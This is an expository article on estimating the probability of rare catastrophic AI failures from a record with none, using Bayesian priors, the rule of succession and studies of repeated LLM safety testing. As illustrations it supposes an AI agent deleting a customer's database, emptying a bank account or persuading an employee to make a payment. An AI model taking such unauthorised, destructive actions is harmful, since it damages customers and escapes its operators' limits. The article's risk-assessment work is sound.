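# Forecasting rare catastrophic AI failures from a record of trials without one

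## Trials, failure rates and exchangeability

Forecasting rare catastrophic AI failures means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster when it has never caused one. Developers, safety reviewers and regulators face this problem whenever they decide whether a system that has behaved well in testing or limited use may run on a larger scale. The standard estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. With no failures on record, that estimate is zero, which hardly anyone believes. The usual alternative is Bayesian: the forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values of the failure rate before looking at the record, then uses the record to revise them.

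Suppose a company operates an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The company has logged 10,000 runs, none of which ended in catastrophe, and plans 1,000,000 more. It wants to know how likely it is that at least one of the planned runs will end in catastrophe.

Each run is a *trial*, one unit of exposure in which the catastrophe either happens or does not. In other settings, a trial might be a single query or a day of service. The past runs form a *clean record* of n = 10,000 trials, and the m = 1,000,000 future runs are the *horizon* of the forecast. The *per-trial failure rate*, written θ, is the probability that any one trial ends in catastrophe. The basic method assumes that θ is the same for every trial. Nobody observes θ, so the forecaster uses a probability distribution over it, called the *prior* before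 seeing the record and the *posterior* afterwards. A *predictive probability* is the probability of a future outcome, averaged over the posterior. For example, a forecaster who gives even odds to θ = 0 and θ = 1/1,000 has a predictive probability of 1/2,000 for a catastrophe on the next run, although θ is not 1/2,000 under either hypothesis.

A *catastrophe* is a failure so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car speeding up on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. A failure counts as a catastrophe only if the system made a disastrous decision in a situation that people could fairly expect it to handle.

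Developers mostly train and grade AI systems on average performance, which a very rare catastrophe barely changes. Suppose each run is scored between 0 and 1, and the probability of catastrophe per run, θ, is 1 in 100,000. Even if every catastrophe scores zero, catastrophes lower the agent's mean score by at most 0.00001, which is too little for a benchmark to detect. This agent would complete 10,000 runs without a catastrophe about 90% of the time. Over the next million runs, it would cause ten catastrophes on average, and its chance of causing none would be about 1 in 22,000. A reviewer therefore needs an estimate of the probability of catastrophe in addition to the average score. Estimating it from a record without a catastrophe requires an assumption about how past and future runs relate, and the standard one is exchangeability.

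### Exchangeability and independence

Trials are *exchangeable* when every reordering of their outcomes is equally probable. For ten runs, an exchangeable forecast gives the same probability to each of the ten sequences that contain exactly one catastrophe. That probability can be as small as the forecaster likes, because exchangeability only requires the ten sequences to be equally probable.

Independence is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of the others. A forecaster who treated the runs as independent, with a failure rate fixed in advance, would make the same forecast for run 10,001 after 10,000 clean runs as before run 1. To learn from the record, a forecaster has to treat the trials as dependent, which exchangeability allows.

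An urn shows the difference. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a French work of 1814, imagined an urn of two balls from which someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Either both balls are white or one is white and one black, and each possibility has probability 1/2 at the start. Let a white draw stand for a clean run and a black draw for a catastrophe. Averaging over the two possible urns gives the probabilities for the first two draws:

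| First two draws | Probability |
|---|---|
| white, white | 5/8 |
| white, black | 1/8 |
| black, white | 1/8 |
| black, black | 1/8 |

The two mixed sequences are equally probable, as exchangeability requires, but the draws are dependent. The chance of white on any single draw is 3/4, so if the draws were independent, the chance of two whites would be 9/16 rather than 5/8. A white draw is evidence for the all-white urn, so it makes further white draws more likely. After two whites, the all-white urn has probability 4/5, and Laplace's answer for a third white is 9/10. If the forecaster knew what the urn contained, the draws would be independent, because each would have a fixed chance of being white whatever came before.

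Laplace also noted that if someone changes the coin at every throw and the observer knows nothing about each new coin, earlier throws give no information about the next one. Similarly, a forecaster can learn from the agent's log only if something in the agent and its work stays the same between the logged runs and future ones.

### De Finetti's theorem

In the urn, exchangeability arose from independent draws with an unknown chance of white. A theorem named after the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that for unlimited sequences of yes/no trials it can arise in no other way. If an infinite sequence of such trials is exchangeable, then there is a probability distribution F over the rate θ such that any particular sequence of n outcomes with k failures has probability

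∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

The integrand is the probability of that sequence when the trials are independent and share the failure rate θ. The integral averages this probability over θ with weights given by the distribution F, which is the prior. To be consistent, a forecaster who regards the trials as exchangeable must therefore make the same forecasts as someone who believes in one fixed but unknown failure rate and has the prior F for it. This helps anyone who doubts that an AI agent has a "true" failure rate in the way that it has a number of parameters. The forecaster only needs to judge that order is irrelevant, and can then work with θ as though it were real. θ can also be interpreted concretely as the proportion of failures that the sequence would approach if it went on forever.

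For a clean record k is zero, and the probability of n clean trials is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over the prior. The predictive probability that the next m trials are clean, given that n have been, follows by division:

P(next m clean | n clean) = ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dF(θ) / ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ dF(θ).

Every forecast from a clean record under exchangeability is a case of this formula with some particular F.

The theorem depends on the sequence being infinite. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *De Finetti theorem*, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent ones, but some finite exchangeable sequences are not. For example, if balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of 10,000 white balls and one black ball, the black ball is equally likely to appear at every position, so the draws are exchangeable. After 10,000 white draws, the next ball is certain to be black.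 No mixture of independent trials behaves like this, because in a mixture each clean trial either shifts belief towards lower failure rates or leaves it unchanged, so the predicted chance of failure cannot rise. Kerns (2006) attributes the difficulty to the negative correlation between draws without replacement, which de Finetti's representation cannot accommodate. A test suite would resemble this urn if it had a fixed list of cases, used each case once, and contained a known number of fatal ones.

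The restriction does little harm for an agent in open-ended use. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) bounds the error from treating a finite stretch of trials as a mixture. If k yes/no trials are the start of an exchangeable sequence of N, the probability of any event in those k trials differs by at most 4k/N from its probability under the closest mixture. If the forecaster could regard the example's 1,010,000 past and future runs as the start of an exchangeable sequence of about 4 billion, the difference would be at most about 0.001. An agent's runs usually have no natural end, and a forecaster who accepts exchangeability for a million runs will seldom have a reason to reject it for a longer sequence of the same kind.

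De Finetti's theorem does not determine which prior a forecaster should hold. Suppose one forecaster is certain that θ is zero and another is certain that it is 1 in 100,000. Both treat the runs as exchangeable, and the 10,000 clean runs change neither opinion. Yet the first sees no risk in the next million runs, while the second thinks a catastrophe is almost inevitable.

The theorem also gives no reason to think the runs are exchangeable. The clean record doesn't either, because 10,000 identical outcomes look the same in any order. The forecaster has to judge exchangeability from knowledge of how the runs came about. The order of the runs matters if, for example, the company replaced the underlying model after run 6,000, or if the logged runs took place in a sealed test environment and the next million will touch real customers' systems. One useful check is to ask whether, before seeing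 any outcome, the forecaster would have given a catastrophe at run 40 the same probability as one at run 400,000. If not, the forecaster does not regard the runs as exchangeable.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecast from past cases is only as accurate as the process behind those cases is similar to the process behind the future one. Car insurers, for example, predict a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. The essay argues that no group of past cases is ever clearly the correct one, and that in practice analysts choose by intuition. It is about human extinction from AI, for which it finds no suitable group at all. A company with 10,000 logged runs is in a better position, but it still has to judge whether those runs resemble the next million closely enough.

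### The sunrise problem and the rule of succession

The oldest worked forecast from a clean record concerns the sun. It goes back to the essay of 1763 in which Thomas Bayes studied an event about which the observer knows nothing before the trials begin. Bayes argued that such an observer has no reason to expect one number of occurrences in n trials rather than another. The number of failures can be anything from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 possibilities, so each has probability 1/(n + 1). A clean record is the possibility of zero failures. The same value follows from a *uniform prior*, which spreads probability evenly over all values of θ between 0 and 1:

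P(n clean) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

To find the probability that one more trial is clean, divide the probability of n + 1 clean trials by the probability of n:

P(next clean | n clean) = [1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the *rule of succession* for a clean record, and it gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial fails. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He assumed that recorded history went back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise every day, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. For the agent, the chance of a catastrophe on run 10,001 is 1 in 10,002, or about 0.01%.

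Richard Price, who edited Bayes's essay for publication and wrote its appendix, had already used the sunrise to answer a different question. He imagined a person new to the world who watches the sun set and wonders whether it will return. Price calculated that after one return, the odds are 3 to 1 that the chance of another exceeds one half. After p returns, the odds are 2ᵖ⁺¹ − 1 to 1. Because one half is a low bar, these odds do not show how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow. The naturalist Buffon, whom Laplace corrected on this point, had put the chance of failure at 1 divided by 2 raised to the number of days on record. Applied to the agent's 10,000 runs, Buffon's formula would give a chance of catastrophe with more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point.

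Price's appendix also shows how uncertain the rate remains after a long clean record. He calculated that after the sun has returned a million times, there is a probability of 0.5352 that the odds on another return are no better than 1,600,000 to 1. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ exceeds some value r after n clean trials is (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹. For the agent, this gives a 37% chance that the failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that it is above 1 in 1,000.

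Both men warned against taking such figures at face value. Price pointed out that the calculation assumes total ignorance of nature, and that uniform experience is no reason to think nothing will ever interrupt it. Laplace added that the odds on the sunrise are far greater for anyone who understands the mechanism that governs days and seasons. Knowledge of the mechanism can also lower a forecaster's confidence in a clean record. For example, a reviewer may know that the agent holds credentials it has never yet had occasion to use, a fact that the count of runs omits. The uniform prior is therefore best treated as a worked example, and a forecaster with such knowledge may well choose a different one.

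The same division extends the rule to any horizon. The probability of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1), so

P(next m clean | n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Multiplying the one-step probabilities gives the same result. The chance that the next trial is clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the chance that the following one is also clean is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for m trials. The factors increase because each clean trial is new evidence for a low failure rate, so it would be wrong to raise the first factor to the power m. With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, the probability that all m trials are clean is 10,001/1,010,001, or just under 1%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 99%.

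## Defining the trial, the failure and the horizon

The 99% forecast for the agent depends on treating one run as one trial, a choice the example did not defend. The company could also have counted queries to the underlying model, days of service or model releases. Suppose each run makes 50 queries, and the 10,000 logged runs took 100 days on a single release. The company will spread the next million runs over a year, in which it will bring out four new releases. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one catastrophe in m future trials is m/(n + m + 1), and each unit puts different numbers into the formula:

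| Trial | Clean record (n) | Horizon (m) | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 500,000 | 50,000,000 | 99% |
| Agent run | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Day of service | 100 | 365 | 78% |
| Model release | 1 | 4 | 67% |

When n is large, the forecast depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to n. Counting queries or runs gives the same answer because the company plans a hundred times as many of each as it has logged. Counting days gives a much smaller ratio because each future day will have about 27 times as many runs as a past day.

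The best unit for a trial is the one whose chance of catastrophe varies least from trial to trial, and that depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If a single answer can do the harm, such as instructions for a weapon, the query is a sensible trial. An agent that empties a bank account has to take a series of steps, each depending on the ones before, so the whole run is a better unit. Days suit hazards that depend on elapsed time, such as an outsider's attack on the servers. If the main worry is a flaw that training may or may not put into a model, the release is the better unit, and the company's 10,000 clean runs count as one clean trial. At the widest scale, a trial can be a new technology, in which case the record is every invention so far and the exposure is every invention still to come.

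### One year or 365 days

With a short record, even dividing the same period into shorter trials changes the forecast. Suppose a system has run for one year without a failure. The uniform prior gives a 33% chance of failure in the next year if the past year counts as one trial, and a 50% chance if it counts as 365 daily trials.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains the discrepancy with two imaginary seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another decade without an earthquake at 2/3, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. In general, dividing the past period into N trials gives a chance of (N + 1)/(2N + 1) that an equally long future period will also have no earthquake.

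The two seismologists disagree because they started from different priors. A uniform prior on a ten-year trial gives a quiet first decade a probability of 1/2, while a uniform prior on a one-year trial gives it only 1/11. For the system with daily trials, a uniform prior gives a clean first year a probability of 1/366, which few people would accept if asked directly.

Sevilla and Erdil's remedy begins by replacing separate trials with continuous exposure. They assume that failures arrive at random at an unknown average rate λ, so the chance of none in a time t is e^(−λt). They then ask for a prior f(λ) that stays the same when someone measures time in days instead of years. For any change of units by a factor c, this requires

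c f(cλ) = f(λ),

which holds only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ. After S failures in an observed time T, this prior gives a chance of (1 + t/T)^(−S) that the next stretch t will be clean.

For a clean record, S is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1, as though failure were impossible. The calculation has broken down, because the 1/λ prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero and a clean record does nothing to remove it. Sevilla and Erdil therefore return to Laplace's rule and let the number of slices grow. With N past trials and Nt/T future ones, the chance of a clean future is

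(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1),

which approaches 1/(1 + t/T), or T/(T + t), as N increases. This is the *time-invariant* rule for a clean record. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure to the data before using the 1/λ prior.

Their full recommendations also cover records that contain failures:

| Failures in observed time T | Chance of no failure in the next t |
|---|---|
| None | (1 + t/T)^(−1) |
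| S > 0, observation period fixed in advance | (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)) |
| S > 0, observation period starts at the first failure | (1 + t/T)^(−S) |

The exponent is smaller in the last row because a period that starts at a failure always contains one, so the initial failure is no evidence about the rate.

For the system with one clean year, the rule gives a 50% chance of failure in the next year, whatever the size of the slices. After ten clean years, the chance would be 9%. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the horizon, or when the forecaster has background knowledge that could supply a better prior. The first warning applies to the agent, whose horizon in runs is a hundred times its record, so the imaginary failure largely determines the answer.

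### Choosing the clock and the starting point

Under the time-invariant rule, the forecast doesn't depend on how finely exposure is divided into trials, but the forecaster still has to choose how to measure exposure. For the agent, the rule gives a 78% chance of catastrophe if exposure accumulates by the day and 99% if it accumulates by the run.

A forecast of a different unprecedented event shows how much this choice can matter. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human) by 2036, given that no one had by the end of 2020. He rejected the uniform prior partly because its forecasts depended on how finely time was divided into trials. It put the chance of AGI within the first ten years of research at 83% with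 two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. He replaced it with priors that do not depend on how finely the same quantity is divided.

The choice of quantity still changed Davidson's central estimate nearly fourfold. The estimate was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% when it was a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain a disproportionate number of trials. Similarly, when a company's agent is gaining customers, a horizon of "one year" is incomplete without a forecast of how many runs that year will contain.

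The record also needs a starting point. Davidson counted mainly from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, because earlier failures to build AGI are poor evidence about later attempts. In a test with the uniform prior, moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raised the estimate for 2036 from 7% to 43%. For the agent, the count should start when the catastrophe first became possible. If the company gave the agent access to its payment system only at run 8,000, the earlier runs are no evidence about the risk of a disastrous payment, and the relevant clean record is about 2,000 runs.

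Restarting the count after each failure has the opposite effect, because it discards the earlier failures. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Counting only from the latest one, in 2015, they put the chance of another before 2030 at 52%. Using the latest three, they put it at 62%. A company that advertises the number of runs "since the last incident" is likewise leaving out earlier failures that it could have used.

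### What counts as a failure

The definition of failure can change a forecast as much as the unit can. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured this effect in language models that fail often enough for their failures to be counted. The study used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. In the main test, four models each answered every prompt 100 times, giving 9,000 answers per model. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each answer as safe, harmful, lacking an explicit refusal, incoherent, or both incoherent and harmful.

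Broadwater treated each answer as an independent trial, as an approximation, and multiplied the failure rate by 100,000 to get the expected number of incidents in that many queries. For two of the models, the study reports the result under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (Strict) | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers to harmful requests without an explicit refusal (Medium) | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
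| Also incoherent answers (Broad) | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Going from the strict to the broad definition multiplies Gemma's expected incidents by 3.6 and GPT-OSS's by 6.2. Gemma often answered harmful requests without refusing, while GPT-OSS produced nonsense in about 6% of its answers. A developer worried about dangerous instructions and one worried about broken customer service would therefore get very different comparisons from the same 18,000 answers. A conventional test with three answers per prompt had given the models nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1.

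The middle definition depends heavily on the labelling rule. If a request had harmful intent, the judge had to mark any answer without an explicit refusal as a failure, even an evasive one that gave no direct help. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen labels by hand and recommends checking this boundary further, since the failure rates are particularly sensitive to it.

Broadwater drew the prompts from a list of risky requests, so the failure rates per 100,000 queries apply only to queries of that kind. If one customer query in 1,000 resembled them and the rest were harmless, Gemma's 5,361 strict failures per 100,000 would fall to about five. Repeating the same 90 prompts also gives little information about risky prompts outside the set. The definition of the trial should also include the model's settings. GPT-OSS's failure rate under the broadest definition fell from about 8% to about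 3% when Broadwater raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, which makes a model's word choices more random.

Even the strict definition covers many answers that nobody would call catastrophic. When a record shows no failures, the more usual risk is that the definition is too narrow and leaves some out. Suppose the agent deleted a customer's database at run 4,000 and an engineer restored it from a backup. If only permanent loss counts, the company still has 10,000 clean runs, but if any unauthorised deletion counts, it has a failure. Either definition is defensible, provided the company chose it before it knew about run 4,000.

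A definition also needs a waiting period. If the agent writes code with a security hole, an attacker may not find it for months, so last week's runs are not yet known to be free of failures. The company can leave recent runs out of n until their waiting period has passed.

### Technologies as draws from an urn

The broadest use of the argument treats the whole history of invention as a clean record. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He does not calculate the chance of drawing a black ball, and he leaves open whether the urn contains one, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that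 it doesn't.

RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, put numbers on the urn using Laplace's rule. He took a black ball to mean human extinction and tried four measures of a draw:

| One draw | Future draws per past draw | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| A year since the start of farming | 0.01 | 1% |
| A year in the last 250 | 0.4 | 28% |
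| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 1.6 | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 9.5 | 90% |

Changing the unit from $1 billion to $2 billion makes little difference to the answer, because the ratio of future to past draws stays the same. Changing it from years to dollars can make a large difference, so Harling's view that the answer is probably not very sensitive to the unit holds only for the first kind of change. The record gives no reason to prefer one measure over another, so the range from 1% to 90% reflects the choice of measure.

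The draws would also have to be exchangeable, but hardly anyone would think the plough was as likely to be a black ball as an engineered virus. Harling admits that black balls may lie deeper in the urn, in which case thousands of early white draws are little evidence about later ones. It is also unclear what counts as one ball, because Bostrom's "technology" includes scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies.

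Bostrom's own account gives another reason to think the order of draws may matter. He writes that a period of vulnerability can end when a protective technology arrives. An easily made weapon might therefore destroy a civilisation with no defence against it but do limited damage to one that already had the defence. The colour of the ball would then depend on earlier draws. Cirkovic (2024) accepts that the urn may be useful in philosophical thought experiments but distrusts it as a model of the real world, and objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove.

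Among other objections, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out in a comment on RobertHarling's post that nobody survives extinction to record it. If the risk had been 10% a year for 250 years, humanity would almost certainly be gone, but any survivors would have a record with no extinction in it, and Laplace's rule would give them a risk of about 0.4% for the next year. Harling replied that this may not apply to Bostrom's black balls. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, and either would leave survivors to record it.

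Sempere also gave some probability to an urn with no black balls, which the uniform prior excludes. He was more interested in identifying specific routes to extinction and estimating their probabilities, for example from nuclear close calls. The objections show that the absence of a black ball so far does not support any particular estimate of the risk over the next century, though they do not show that the risk is low.

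### Writing the definitions down

A company can avoid some of these problems by fixing its terms before anyone looks at the record. Otherwise it can pick whichever unit gives the most comfortable forecast, or whichever definition of failure leaves the record clean. For the agent, a written statement would cover:

- the trial: one run from the first instruction to the last action, with the model version, tools, permissions and settings
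- the start of the record: the first run in which the agent had the access that makes the catastrophe possible
- the failure: the kind and amount of harm that counts, who decides, and how long to wait before calling a run clean
- the horizon: the number of future runs up to the next review, with the usage forecast behind it and any expected change in the kind of work
- a second plausible unit, such as days or releases, with a commitment to report the forecast under both

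## Choosing a prior over the failure rate

After settling its definitions, the company still needs a prior to turn its 10,000 clean runs into a forecast. The forecasts so far have used the uniform prior, which implies a 50% chance of catastrophe on the first run, and nobody who believed that would have switched the agent on. Other priors are more consistent with the decision to launch, but the probabilities of catastrophe on run 10,001 under commonly used priors differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

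### The Beta prior and its update

Forecasters usually pick a prior from the *Beta* family. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the distribution Beta(a, b), whose density at the rate θ is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

If the failure rate is θ, n trials in a row are clean with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Updating on a clean record means multiplying the prior by this probability, which raises the exponent of (1 − θ) by n and changes nothing else. The posterior is therefore Beta(a, b + n). Since the mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), the forecast for the next trial is

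P(next trial fails | n clean) = a/(a + b + n).

The numbers a and b act as counts of catastrophes and clean trials in an imagined earlier record, to which the forecaster adds the real one. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has one imagined trial of each kind, so the formula gives the rule of succession, 1/(n + 2). A longer imagined record represents a firmer opinion. Beta(100, 100) also gives the first trial a 50% chance of catastrophe, but after 10,000 clean trials it still puts the chance at about 1%, compared with 0.01% under Beta(1, 1).

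The imagined counts need not be whole numbers. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, derived the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2) by requiring that a forecast not depend on whether the forecaster works with the failure rate, the odds of failure or some other scale. The *Jeffreys prior* puts more weight than the uniform prior on rates near 0 and near 1. It gives the agent a 1 in 20,002 chance of failing on the next run, about half the chance under the uniform prior.

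Lowering a further reduces the forecast almost in proportion. Beta(0.01, 1) puts the chance of catastrophe on run 10,001 at one in a million. This prior is a strong assumption, even though it adds only a hundredth of an imagined catastrophe. Before the first run, it puts 81% probability on failure rates below one in a billion and about 50% on rates below 10⁻³⁰. As a approaches zero, the forecast after a clean record also approaches zero, which is the naive estimate of failures divided by trials.

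### Uncertainty about the order of magnitude

A reviewer may have no idea whether the agent's failure rate is closer to one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. The uniform prior represents this badly, since it puts 90% of its probability on rates above 10%. A *log-uniform* prior gives every factor of ten the same probability. If it runs from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1, it covers eight factors of ten, and each gets a probability of 1/8.

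The reviewer has to choose a lower limit, because without one the prior would break down on a clean record, as Sevilla and Erdil's 1/λ prior did. For a lower limit L far below 1/n, and an upper limit far above it, the chance that the next trial fails is approximately

1 / (n [ln(1/(nL)) − 0.577]).

With n = 10,000 and L = 10⁻⁹, the bracket is about 10.9, so the forecast is 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, roughly an eleventh of the forecast from the uniform prior. The forecast is not very sensitive to the lower limit L. Raising L a millionfold, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, raises the forecast by a factor of about four, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

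### The rule of three

Statisticians who prefer to avoid priors often use the *rule of three*, which sets the upper bound on the failure rate θ at the value where n trials would all be clean 5% of the time. Solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives θ ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the agent's 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, and at any higher rate a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

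Interpreting the rule of three as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 requires a prior over the rate. The uniform prior gives almost exactly that result, so someone who interprets the rule this way is in effect using a uniform prior. Other priors give lower bounds at the same 95% probability: 1.9 in 10,000 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.5 in 10,000 under the log-uniform prior.

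The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not a forecast. Using 3/n as the chance that the next run fails would give about three times the uniform prior's estimate. Reviewers can agree on the bound even if they disagree about the prior. But the bound can still allow many catastrophes. After 10,000 runs without one, it is 3 in 10,000, and a rate that high would mean about 300 catastrophes in the next million runs.

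### Allowing for "never"

The priors above are all continuous, so they spread probability over a range of rates and give none to any single value, including zero. For any rate above zero, however small, the chance that m more trials are all clean shrinks towards zero as m grows. A forecaster with a continuous prior must therefore be certain that an endless series of runs would eventually include a catastrophe, no matter how long the clean record is. Under Beta(0.01, 1), the agent would need about 10³⁴ more runs before a catastrophe became as likely as not. Even so, a reviewer who thinks the agent may be incapable of causing the catastrophe cannot express that view with a continuous prior.

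Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to explain how evidence supports laws of nature. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) explains that Laplace's calculation makes tomorrow's sunrise nearly certain but gives zero probability to the sun rising forever. Around 1920, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch argued that evidence can make a general law probable only if the law has a positive probability to begin with. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later built a system of inductive logic in which a law covering infinitely many cases had probability zero on any finite evidence. He answered that people who rely on a law need only the probability that the next case will conform to it. A company with a fixed horizon can give much the same answer, because it needs a forecast for only a million runs.

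Jeffreys's remedy was to give the law itself a positive prior probability. For a failure rate, this means a *point mass at zero*, a positive probability that θ is exactly zero. Laplace's urn already had a prior of this kind, with probability 1/2 on the all-white urn. Costa describes a version that puts half the prior on θ = 0 and spreads the other half uniformly between 0 and 1. A clean record of n trials is certain if θ is zero and has probability 1/(n + 1) under the uniform prior. Observing one therefore multiplies the odds that θ is zero by n + 1, and the probability that the failure never happens rises from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the agent, that is 99.99%.

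Costa objects that the size of the point mass is arbitrary and that no data can supply it. The shape of the other half matters just as much. Suppose the reviewer keeps half the prior on zero but makes the rest log-uniform from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1. The log-uniform half gives 10,000 clean runs a 59% chance, so the clean record is only weak evidence against it. The probability of zero rises from 50% to 63%, and the chance that the next run fails is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. With the uniform half, that chance is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, about 340 times lower. The uniform half is more pessimistic before the trials but leads to a lower forecast after them. It puts most of its probability on high failure rates, so the clean record all but eliminates it and leaves the point mass with nearly all the probability.

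Some statisticians have proposed replacing the probability of a law with a measure of confidence, which is 1 as long as every observation agrees with the law and 0 after the first exception. Costa considers this a rule for acting, not a measure of belief. It would not work as a safety rule, because a single clean run would justify full confidence in the agent, and only a catastrophe would remove that confidence.

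A forecaster who uses a point mass also has to revise its weight after every trial. Davidson shows why with a red button that either never makes a sound or makes one on half of all presses. Someone who gives each possibility 50% and never changes those weights will put the chance of a sound at 25% on every press. That implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses, even though they believe there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound.

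### When an exact zero is credible

Engineers use a practical version of the point mass. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use it to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software for far more flights than anyone could test. Certification relies mostly on checking documents and code. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they list. On their account, meeting more objectives makes the regulator more confident that the software has no fault that could cause a failure of the relevant severity. The checks are not meant to find faults, since finding any at that stage would cast doubt on the whole development process.

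Let p be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and let θ be its failure rate if it is not. The chance of m clean flights is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)ᵐ.

The second term shrinks as m grows, but the first does not depend on m. If p is 0.99, the chance that all future flights are clean is at least 99%, however many there are. The lifetime of an aircraft type may include 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000. Under a uniform prior with no point mass, 1,000 clean flights would leave about a 0.001% chance that the next 100 million were all clean, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from p.

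Rushby and colleagues presented this as a theory that still needed testing. They suggested estimating p either by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address, or by counting how many certified systems in service had never failed. They acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses. They also thought certifiers would want some assurance in case the software did contain a fault, and that this would require flight experience.

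It is harder to argue that a neural network's failure rate is exactly zero. Engineers can trace each written requirement for aircraft software to the code that implements it. A network's behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "never delete a customer's database" to particular weights in the same way. A language model also gives some positive probability to every possible next word fragment, so unless the surrounding software discards the unlikely ones, the model can in principle produce any text, including a destructive command. Always choosing the most probable fragment removes this randomness, but some untested input might still make the destructive command the most probable one.

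A failure rate of exactly zero is more believable when it depends on something outside the network. An agent without credentials for the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever its weights contain. Engineers can write requirements for a separate program that rejects every transfer above $100, and check it as they would aircraft software. Each safeguard blocks one route to the catastrophe. The agent might still persuade an employee to make the payment, or the program might contain a bug, so the reviewer should set p below 1.

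The reviewer rarely needs the failure rate to be exactly zero. If the rate is no higher than some small value ε, the chance of at least one catastrophe in m runs is at most mε. At a rate of 10⁻¹², the chance of a catastrophe in the agent's next million runs is at most one in a million, which is close to zero. The reviewer can therefore assign some prior probability to rates too low to matter over the runs in question, which is easier to defend than assigning it to a rate of exactly zero. For a hundred times as many runs, ε would have to be a hundred times lower to give the same assurance.

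### Why the clean record does not settle the matter

The table shows what six priors imply for the agent. The middle column gives each prior's probability, before any runs, that all 10,000 would be clean.

| Prior | Chance given in advance to 10,000 clean runs | Chance that run 10,001 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.01% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.56% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
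| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 | 59% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Half at zero, half log-uniform | 80% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 91% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Half at zero, half uniform | 50% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

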